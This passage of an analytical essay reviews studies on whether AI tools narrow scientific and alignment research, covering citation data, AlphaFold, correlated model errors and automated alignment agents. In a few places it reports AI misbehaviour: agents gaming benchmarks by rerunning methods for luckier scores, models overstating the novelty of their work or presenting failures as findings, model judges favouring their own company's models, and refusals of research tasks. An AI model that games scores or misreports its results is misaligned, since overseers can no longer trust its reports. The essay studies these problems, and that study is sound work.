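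Hao and colleagues offer some evidence of duplicated work. They compared pairs of papers that cite the same source. Pairs with no citation between them were typically further apart in content than pairs with one, but the closest pairs without a citation were much closer than the closest pairs with one. Some of these scientists may have done nearly the same study without knowing about each other. However, the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance tends to be smaller in a larger set, which may explain part of the difference.

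Citations to AI-augmented papers are also less evenly spread than citations to other papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all. Scientists' attention is therefore concentrated on a few AI papers, though those papers may not be alike.

Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. In one study, those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These gaps are probably due partly to differences between the scientists who use AI and those who don't, and their size depends heavily on the details of the analysis. An earlier preprint of the study, which covered 67.9 million papers, reported only a 67% increase in output.

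*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of existing knowledge, and 5 percentage points more likely to introduce new terms. These results resemble those of the tests in the previous section, where AI proposed many combinations of existing work. But papers can each be novel and still have much in common. For example, if a hundred papers were each the first to apply neural networks to a different disease, each would make a new combination, but all would use the same kind of method.

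### Scientists who moved into new fields

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) traced the publication histories of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical research, instead of comparing groups of papers. They sorted each of the scientists' papers into one of 26 fields. The table shows how the scientists' work changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

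| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in a field that was new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% |
| Average number of fields per scientist | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Papers outside the scientist's main field | 39.7% | 44.6% |

If the trend before 2023 had continued, only about 29% of scientists would have entered a new field in 2025. Scientists also moved further from the literature they usually cited. This change was largest among advanced researchers and among scientists in non-English-speaking low- and middle-income countries, while junior researchers changed little. AI may have made it easier to read and write about unfamiliar subjects in English, but the pandemic and changes in funding could also have affected what people worked on.

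Part of the increase could come from how Zheng and colleagues chose the scientists. Everyone in the sample had at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 in a biomedical archive, which favours people who were productive in those years. Someone who publishes more papers will usually appear in more fields. Zheng and colleagues report that the increase remains when they adjust for the number of papers, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

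To look for a connection with AI, they estimated how much each paper's wording resembled text from a language model. They then compared 244,062 scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with 211,911 whose papers showed few, matching the groups on career stage, field, country group and output. The group with strong signs of AI writing worked in more fields and entered new ones more often. This was already true before 2023, when hardly anyone could have been using a chat assistant, but the gap grew afterward.

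Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists took up AI more readily and that AI may then have reinforced their habits. The growing gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove that AI caused any of the change, because the gap might have kept growing without AI if the two groups were already diverging. The measure also detects AI use in writing, not in choosing a topic. It is still a reasonable proxy, because a survey of 816 scientists found that those who write with AI are much more likely to use it for other research tasks.

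Most of these results concern individual range, but Zheng and colleagues examined collective range by looking at how papers were distributed over more than 3,000 topics. The distribution became more even in the major fields after 2022. Scientists who published outside their own field also spread out more evenly over other fields. This is evidence that collective range widened, at least when counted by topic. Scientists working on different topics may still have been using more similar methods or testing more similar hypotheses.

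The scientists' collaborators also came from more fields than before. But among scientists who used AI heavily in their writing, how varied their own work was depended less on how varied their collaborators were. Some of them may be using AI for help they would once have got from a colleague in another field. That could widen what one person can do, but a statistician who asks an assistant about cell biology doesn't get the objections a cell biologist would raise unprompted.

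### What users of language models cite

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints and 246 million visits to scientific documents online. They used a detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. Scientists who had adopted these models read and cited more diverse work than other scientists did, including more books, recent documents and documents with few citations.

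This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that the real papers language models cite are disproportionately popular. But that finding came from asking the models for references, and scientists can use a model to write while finding their sources in other ways. The adopters may also have read more widely before they adopted AI, just as the heavy AI writers in Zheng and colleagues' study had already worked more widely.

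The shift towards little-cited documents is more direct evidence about the range of ideas scientists consider collectively than a count of each scientist's sources would be. If many scientists moved some of their citations from famous papers to obscure ones, citations across the field would normally become less concentrated, but not if a tool sent them all to the same obscure papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues also reported that scientists produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers after adopting language models, depending on their field and background. The researchers counted a scientist as an adopter from the first month in which the detector flagged one of that scientist's abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to this rule, which can produce an apparent increase even if the models have no effect.

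Suppose a scientist has a 50% chance of submitting a paper each month, and the detector flags 20% of papers at random. The months before the first flag can't include any month with a flagged paper, so the scientist will have submitted a paper in only 44% of them. After the first flag, the rate returns to 50%, so output seems to rise by an eighth although the scientist's behaviour hasn't changed. Renault and colleagues found the same kind of false increase when they flagged papers at random, when they flagged neutral keywords and when they used data from before ChatGPT.

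*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines the same timing problem and defends the link between language model use and how much scientists publish. This dispute affects the result on citations only if that comparison relies on the same dates.

### Topic diversity in 2.5 million papers

The range of ideas across science could have narrowed without a difference appearing between AI users and non-users, for instance if non-users follow topics that AI users made popular. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whole disciplines over time, so they didn't need to identify users. They analysed the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

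They described each paper by how often it used each word or scientific term. For every year, they drew thousands of random pairs of papers and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. If $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the shares of term $t$ in the two papers, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}}$$

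The difference between two papers is 0 when they use the same terms equally often and 1 when they share no terms. A discipline's topic diversity in a given year is the average difference over all pairs of papers.

Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily from 2015, though the decline slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers gathering around subjects such as deep learning, so AI is involved in this narrowing as a subject of study. The decline began seven years before ChatGPT was released, so chat assistants can't have started it.

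In the health and life sciences, topic diversity seemed to fall faster after 2022, when language models arrived, in large part because more and more biomedical papers include standard text about licences, open access and authors' contributions. Suppose two papers have no terms in common, and a publisher adds the same statement to both. If the statement makes up 5% of the terms in each, the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.97, although the research is as different as before. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared. They suspect that the rest comes from standard phrases they missed.

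The average distance between papers' texts can stay close to 1 even when a field loses many of its topics. In a hypothetical field with 100 equally popular topics, where papers on the same topic are 0.90 apart and papers on different topics are 0.99 apart, the average distance is 0.989. If half the topics vanish and the others take over their papers, it falls only to 0.988. Bekkerman and colleagues used enough pairs to detect a change of that size, but it would look almost flat on a graph, and other small changes in how people write could hide it.

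Their results are evidence against a large, sudden narrowing of topics since 2022. They cannot rule out an effect of AI, because topics might have become more varied without it. Larivière and colleagues could not rule out an effect of online journals for the same reason. The results also do not contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who compared two groups of papers rather than one year with the next.

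### AlphaFold and less-studied proteins

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, allows a better test of cause and effect. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, so researchers had not determined the structures of most known proteins. In July 2021, they suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

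Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold's predictions added little new information, with research on proteins that had none, for which they added much more. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their database already had a structure. If AlphaFold made it easier to study a protein, research on those without one should have grown faster after 2021. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. For example, if papers on proteins with a structure rose by 10% and papers on those without one rose by 30%, the relative increase would be 1.30/1.10 − 1, or about 18%.

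Basic research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on solved ones. The new papers on unsolved proteins were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests its predictions contributed to the shift. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, though the data were noisy and drug development takes time.

In this case, a single tool that gave everyone the same predictions widened the range of proteins that biologists studied. The predictions removed an obstacle that had kept biologists away from certain proteins, and researchers still chose their own questions. However, when a predicted structure is wrong, everyone who relies on it may make the same mistake.

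Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found narrowing in a different part of the same science. They looked at structures that laboratories solved by experiment and compared proteins by how much of their shape AlphaFold could predict with high confidence. For a protein that it could predict completely, AlphaFold raised the number of newly deposited structures by 41%. The increase came from further structures of already solved proteins, which rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and these proteins tended to be close relatives of known ones. Structures with unfamiliar overall shapes became less common.

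The two studies measured different activities. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does may find a predicted structure good enough and start work without first determining the structure by experiment. That would produce more papers on unsolved proteins without producing more solved structures. Meanwhile, structural biologists can start from a prediction and do more detailed experiments, such as testing how a known protein changes shape when a drug binds to it. AlphaFold could therefore widen the range of proteins that biologists write about while narrowing the range they examine by experiment.

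The evidence on experiments is not settled, however. Hill and Stein describe another 2026 study, by Qian, which found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. This is hard to reconcile with the 41% increase. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the narrowing could also affect future AI systems, because developers train them on experimental structures. Those systems would have plenty of data on familiar kinds of proteins but little on unfamiliar ones.

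### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counts as using AI and whose range it measures.

| Study | What counts as AI use | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | An AI method in the title or abstract, since 1980 | AI-augmented papers with other papers | AI-augmented papers cover less ground |
| Zheng and colleagues | Wording that resembles a language model's | Scientists before and after 2022, and heavy with light AI writers | Scientists work in more fields, and topics are more evenly spread |
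| Kusumegi and colleagues | An abstract that a detector flags | Users of language models with non-users | Users cite more diverse work |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Not measured | Whole disciplines from year to year | Little change in earlier trends |
| Hill and Stein | Access to AlphaFold's predictions | Proteins with and without an earlier structure | More research on less-studied proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | Access to AlphaFold's predictions | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly | More experiments, but on familiar kinds of proteins |

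The same paper can count as AI research in one study and not in another. Suppose a heart specialist uses a chat assistant to learn some engineering, then designs a new valve and has the assistant polish the text. Zheng and colleagues would count the specialist as a heavy user of AI for writing who is entering a new field. Hao and colleagues would put the paper in the group without AI, because the abstract describes a valve and not a neural network. Many papers that rely on an AlphaFold structure may also not say so in the title or abstract. Some of the widening due to AI could therefore appear in the *Nature* study's comparison group, which would increase the gap that Hao and colleagues attribute to AI.

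The studies also differ in how well they separate the effect of AI from other causes. The two AlphaFold studies do this best, because the predictions arrived suddenly and helped with some proteins more than others. But AlphaFold performs one specialised task and doesn't suggest what to study. The studies of language models concern tools much closer to the assistants that experts consult, but the scientists who use these tools chose to do so and already differed from their colleagues.

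The records suggest that language models have not caused a large narrowing of the topics scientists study, and that scientists who use them tend to work and read more broadly. The records offer much less evidence on hypotheses and methods. A thousand papers on a thousand proteins would look diverse in most of these studies even if each tested the first hypothesis an assistant suggested. The laboratory experiments found that people's ideas became more alike when they all worked on the same problem, which can't be detected by counting topics.

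None of these studies reports whether a large group of assistant users covers fewer hypotheses than an equally large group of similar scientists without assistants, the comparison that would most directly address collective range. Zheng and colleagues matched two such groups but compared the breadth of the average scientist in each.

The records also lag behind the technology. A paper published in 2025 may describe a project that began in 2023, when few scientists used language models for more than writing and coding. Most papers that scientists have worked on with coding agents in 2026 have not been published yet.

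## Alignment research done with AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It includes training models to avoid known faults, such as flattering users, and looking for ways to supervise systems that may one day know more than the people in charge of them.

A narrow range of ideas could do more harm in alignment research than in most sciences. The field is small, so if a few dozen people drop an approach, nobody may be left working on it. Researchers also often can't find out whether they were right. A chemist with a wrong theory will probably get a result that contradicts it eventually, but many claims about alignment concern future systems, or behaviour that a model would show only rarely. Anthropic, which does much of this research, calls measuring the success of such work "enormously challenging".

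Alignment researchers also get help from the AI systems they study, or from closely related ones. Suppose one company's models all tend to mistake confident answers for honest ones. If a researcher asks one of them to design a test for dishonesty, the test may miss confident lies, and another of the company's models may then mark those lies as honest. Everyone who relied on that company's models would get a test with the same gap. A biologist's AI assistant can also make systematic errors about proteins, but those errors are unrelated to how proteins behave.

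The opposite argument is that AI labour is cheap enough to widen the range of ideas researchers explore. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people will have more time for vague and risky ones, and agents could try ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried. The agents in their experiment cost about $22 an hour, including computing. For a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced human researchers $150 an hour.

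### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A researcher could guard against one model's blind spots by consulting another company's model, if the second model doesn't share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared errors using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

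| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, actual average | 42% | 60% |

More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. On Helm, the study's regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. Consulting the best models of two rival companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it might seem. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

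Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose test-takers who get a question wrong choose the three wrong options 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two people who both got it wrong, answering independently, would pick the same option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595). Answer keys can also contain errors, in which case two models that both give the correct answer will seem to share a mistake. Comparing the models with people who took the same tests would show how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

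*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company the most. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias towards models that resemble the judge. In one part of their test, Google's Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models.

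Using a second AI model to look for flaws in a safety test helps unless it misses every flaw that the first one misses. If each model misses 20% of the flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If the second model misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, together they miss 10%, which is still better than the 20% that one model misses alone.

Adding many more models may not remove the overlap either. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Every employer was probably right to reject some of these applicants, so the gap overstates the harm. But if every funder screened applications with AI, they could all reject the same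 unusual research proposal.

These studies used exam questions and CVs, and most of the models are now several generations old. The results make it plausible that different companies' models would overlook the same alignment flaw, but neither study tested that.

### Agents that start from the same place

Wen and colleagues gave a team of nine AI agents an open alignment problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents must find a way to train a stronger model on those labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

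The agents all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could read one another's findings. Each agent started with a different broad research direction in one version of the experiment and with no assigned direction in the other. To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents with different directions continued to explore a wider range of families, improved faster and reached a higher score.

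The agents' best result was 0.97, after five days and 800 agent-hours. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. It is less clear whether the agents' methods work elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

An AI model may not be able to supply the different starting points itself. During development, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and this pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. If a field let one model set its agenda, its research could therefore cluster around the same ideas about as much as the work of agents given no agenda.

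Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They had five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and taking harmful actions to gain power. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and saw the benchmark scores. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

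On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. The effective number of training methods was therefore about 1.1. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the dominant literature on each failure. The five agents were also far from independent, because they all read the same survey of earlier work and followed a shared leaderboard. Scientists who put their own questions to separate assistants would probably converge less.

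It isn't clear that people would have done better. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had a language model rate the novelty of ideas on two of the failures. They also ran a version in which agents could only use methods that the language model rated as novel enough.

| Novelty score | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
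|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method, with novelty required | 64 | 66 |

By this measure, the agents' usual methods were about as novel as the human ideas, and their methods were much more novel when they were asked for novelty. But the comparison included only one human idea on power seeking and four on sycophancy, and a language model scoring novelty may judge it the same way the agents do. Each idea was also scored separately, so the scores can't show whether the human ideas differed more from one another than the agents' methods did.

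### When a benchmark makes up for narrowness

Convergence seems to have done little to hurt the performance of Chen and colleagues' agents. Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap between the original model and a perfect benchmark score. Teams that explored more kinds of method did not do better. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference in 30 runs, and neither did giving five agents five different human ideas.

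This appears to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, in which different starting points helped a lot. One explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents first surveyed the literature, which may have led them to a good method anyway. The agents could also abandon the human idea after a fair try, and they saw a score after each attempt, so they could correct a poor start. On jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), for example, they switched to a different kind of training when it worked better. In Zollman's simulations of scientists, too, variety matters less when evidence comes quickly and clearly.

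Sharing results also seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents posted their findings, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23%. The comparison is based on a single run of each version, so it is only suggestive.

Good benchmark scores can obscure the downside of considering a narrow range of ideas. The agents required to be novel matched or beat the others on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also tested the resulting models with Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to bring out bad behaviour. The novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Someone who looked only at the benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer either method, and might never have tried the one that made the model less power-seeking.

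The results also overstate the agents' advantage over people. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the agents could learn from about 150 attempts on each failure, while the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

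### Where cheap labour goes

Agents can do this work cheaply because a computer can score the result. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Without a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. They also cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people judge the work badly, because people miss the errors.

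Cheap AI labour could therefore reduce the share of research on problems without benchmarks, even if the amount of that research grows. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally between problems with benchmarks and problems without. Agents then add the work of 900 more researchers, all on problems with benchmarks. The other problems still get the work of 50 people, but their share of the field's effort falls from 50% to 5%. If the agents do the benchmark work so well that all 100 people move to the other problems, those problems get twice as much work as before, but their share is only 10%.

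The benefit Wen and colleagues expect depends on people making that move. People may not make it, because benchmark work will produce most of the new results, and results attract readers and funding. Messeri and Crockett warn that a scientific field can mistake the questions its AI tools can answer for all the questions it has, and their warning applies to alignment research.

Shared blind spots are also most worrying where there is no outside test. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model from the same company. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. But the audit covered the same ten failures the training was meant to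 fix, so it could have missed other faults that both Claude models share.

### Efficient experiments and familiar ideas

Other tests of AI models on AI research suggest that they are much better at pursuing a given problem than at finding a new approach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. A model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions and couldn't use AI to design their experiments.

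Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, typically reaching the same score with less than half as much computing. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. These results support the argument that cheap AI labour lets a field try more things with the same equipment.

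However, *TasteVal* does not measure the range of ideas a model considers. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they test only the last two. Each model attempts a task six times, and its score would be the same whether those attempts used six different approaches or the same one. The tasks also give quick feedback and are easy to verify, unlike much of alignment research.

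In the study, Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, both refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell what prompted the refusals. Safety researchers often have to work with harmful requests and deceptive models. If they all depended on assistants with the same refusal rules, the same experiments could become harder for everyone.

Models have done worse when asked to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each to develop a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable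 5 achieved none. Sol's gain seems to have come from existing methods, and both models' reports overstated how new their work was.

The two models come from rival companies, but both responded to failure by repeating nearly identical training runs, which can produce a better score by chance. Similarly, 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result. If many laboratories used such agents without checking for this, they could all report that useless methods work. However, Owen and Bye's test covers only one problem, and both companies have since released newer models.

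Epoch has also tested models on its staff's everyday work, such as planning research projects and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

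A second round of tests in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A researcher who keeps asking a model for alternatives may get past the answers everyone else gets, but an agent working alone might never look for alternatives.

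The models also preferred their own output to better human work. As an earlier section described, GPT-4.1 similarly favoured proposals that student teams had written with AI. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and aren't about alignment, so the results may not carry over exactly. But a researcher who asks an assistant to compare its idea with a colleague's should expect some bias towards its own.

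A much larger experiment, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), provides similar evidence. In it, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models, for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. Low novelty doesn't prove a narrow range of ideas, since unoriginal studies could still cover many different subjects.

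### Choosing which proposals to pursue

Cheap AI agents could produce far more research proposals than people have time to read, so researchers may ask AI to choose among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety by comparing their preferences on 92 pairs of proposals with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

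With only 92 pairs, a 60% result is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. The test also used pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences after discussing their disagreements, and less clear-cut pairs would presumably be harder.

If every laboratory used the same weak model to judge proposals, they would all tend to reject the same good ones. But the researchers' preferences don't prove quality, because experienced people may favour approaches they know. Some of the model's judgments that differ from theirs could be better. Nobody can tell which without carrying out the rejected proposals, and even then the results may be inconclusive.

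### How concentrated the topics already are

Some of the similarity among AI-generated alignment ideas comes from the field itself. When nearly all the agents treated sycophancy the same way, they were following a method that human researchers had made prominent. An assistant that learns from this literature will tend to pass on its popular methods, including to newcomers who might otherwise have tried something else.

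The 30 human ideas that Chen and colleagues collected give a rough picture of which topics attract researchers. Seven were about jailbreaks, six about deception, five about reward hacking, four each about social bias and sycophancy, three about prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads) and one about power seeking. Nobody submitted an idea on hallucination, privacy or concealing uncertainty. The effective number of topics is 6.3 out of ten. If each idea had fallen on one of the ten topics at random, usually at most one topic would have had no ideas.

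The sample is small, and it may reflect whom Chen and colleagues recruited more than what the field works on, because participants had to have written a paper on one of the ten failures. The list also leaves out problems that lack good benchmarks, such as finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers. A survey of the whole field could show more or less concentration.

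None of the studies in this section compares the range of alignment topics before and after researchers started using AI assistants. The experiments with agents show that copies of one model can converge on a few methods, but they don't show that human researchers who consult such models have done the same. Alignment researchers also change topics when new models behave in unexpected ways, so even a clear shift in topics since 2022 would not by itself show that assistants caused it.

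## How narrowing could be detected and prevented

To detect narrowing and link it to AI, researchers need records of the ideas experts considered before and after they started using an AI assistant, and a comparison with similar experts who didn't use one.

### Signs in the records

The simplest sign of narrowing is that experts cite fewer distinct sources in the same number of briefs or papers. A bar association could draw 1,000 citations at random from tenancy briefs that lawyers filed before they had an assistant and another 1,000 from later briefs, then count the different cases in each sample. A lower count in the later sample would suggest that lawyers as a group were citing a narrower range of cases, even if every brief cited as many as before.

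A growing share of citations going to the most-cited sources is another sign of narrowing, but the level of concentration means little without a comparison. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that fewer than a quarter of AI papers receive 80% of all citations to AI research. Larivière and colleagues found almost the same figure, 24%, for medical papers from 1990. They counted only early citations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a field can clearly be this concentrated without language models.

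Grant applications, including rejected ones, and study plans registered before data collection would be a better record of hypotheses than published papers. Narrowing would appear as growing similarity between proposals from laboratories that don't work together.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) separates how far apart people start from how widely each one explores afterwards. It measures the starting points using only each person's first idea. In the experiment, people and AI models proposed fitness products, which the researchers sorted into 28 categories. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten separate GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6-sol. Every idea fell into three categories, so the lowest possible score was three, and the newer model began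 with nearly the same kind of product each time. Laboratories could use this measure by asking scientists to write down their first hypothesis before discussing a problem.

Shared mistakes are a sign of monoculture. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that organisations using the same model can make systematically correlated errors. Testing for such errors in a profession requires tasks with known answers. Suppose a journal plants one flaw in each of 200 manuscripts and sends them to two groups of reviewers who use the same AI tool. Each group misses 20 flaws. If their mistakes were independent, the groups would have only about two missed flaws in common, so an overlap of 12 would be suspicious. But some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. If two similar groups without AI have six missed flaws in common, the tool may explain only the other six.

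### What can look like narrowing

Growth in output can distort simple measures of diversity in either direction. Suppose lawyers choose at random among 100 equally useful cases. A sample of 100 citations will contain about 63 different cases, and a sample of 200 will contain about 87. The number of distinct cases per citation falls from 0.63 to 0.43, although nobody has changed how they choose. The total number of distinct cases rises, which could hide a real narrowing. Comparing samples of equal size avoids both problems.

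Standard wording can also make texts look more alike than their ideas are, as happened with publishers' statements in biomedical papers. AI editing could do this on a larger scale, so a field that begins to polish its English with AI could seem to converge while its ideas stay as varied as before. Deng and colleagues describe two people who both suggested eating more fruit every day, but in different words. The embedding similarity of their ideas was only 0.37. Two AI ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, scored 0.71, although both products do include sensors, tracking and an app. In their data, the gap in diversity between people and GPT-4o looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories.

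Fashion is harder to rule out as a cause of narrowing, because a new disease or a landmark ruling draws many experts to the same subject at once, with or without AI. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same field helps, because fashion affects both groups.

Experts may also have good reason to agree. If a supreme court overrules twenty precedents, lawyers should stop citing them, and the effective number of cited cases will fall. Reviewers who don't know which lawyers used AI could judge how many of the abandoned sources in a sample were still useful. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar check on AI research proposals that no human paper matched, and reviewers mostly rated them as weaker. Researchers can also look at timing, since agreement is more suspicious before any decisive experiment than after one.

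### Giving groups access at different times

The best way to find out whether a tool causes narrowing is to take similar groups and choose at random which get it first. Suppose 40 legal aid offices handle the same kinds of tenancy disputes. Twenty get an AI assistant in January and the other twenty get it a year later. Researchers pool each group's briefs from the year before January and from the year after, draw the same number of citations from each pool, and calculate the effective number of cited cases. Pooling the briefs ensures that the result reflects the range of the whole group.

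The results in this table are invented.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the assistant | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| Offices still waiting | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the assistant | | | −4 |

The waiting offices lost two without the assistant, perhaps because of a new leading case. If the offices using the assistant would have lost two anyway, the assistant caused a loss of four, or about a tenth of the starting number. Looking only at the users would have given a loss of six. Hill and Stein used the same difference-in-differences method for AlphaFold.

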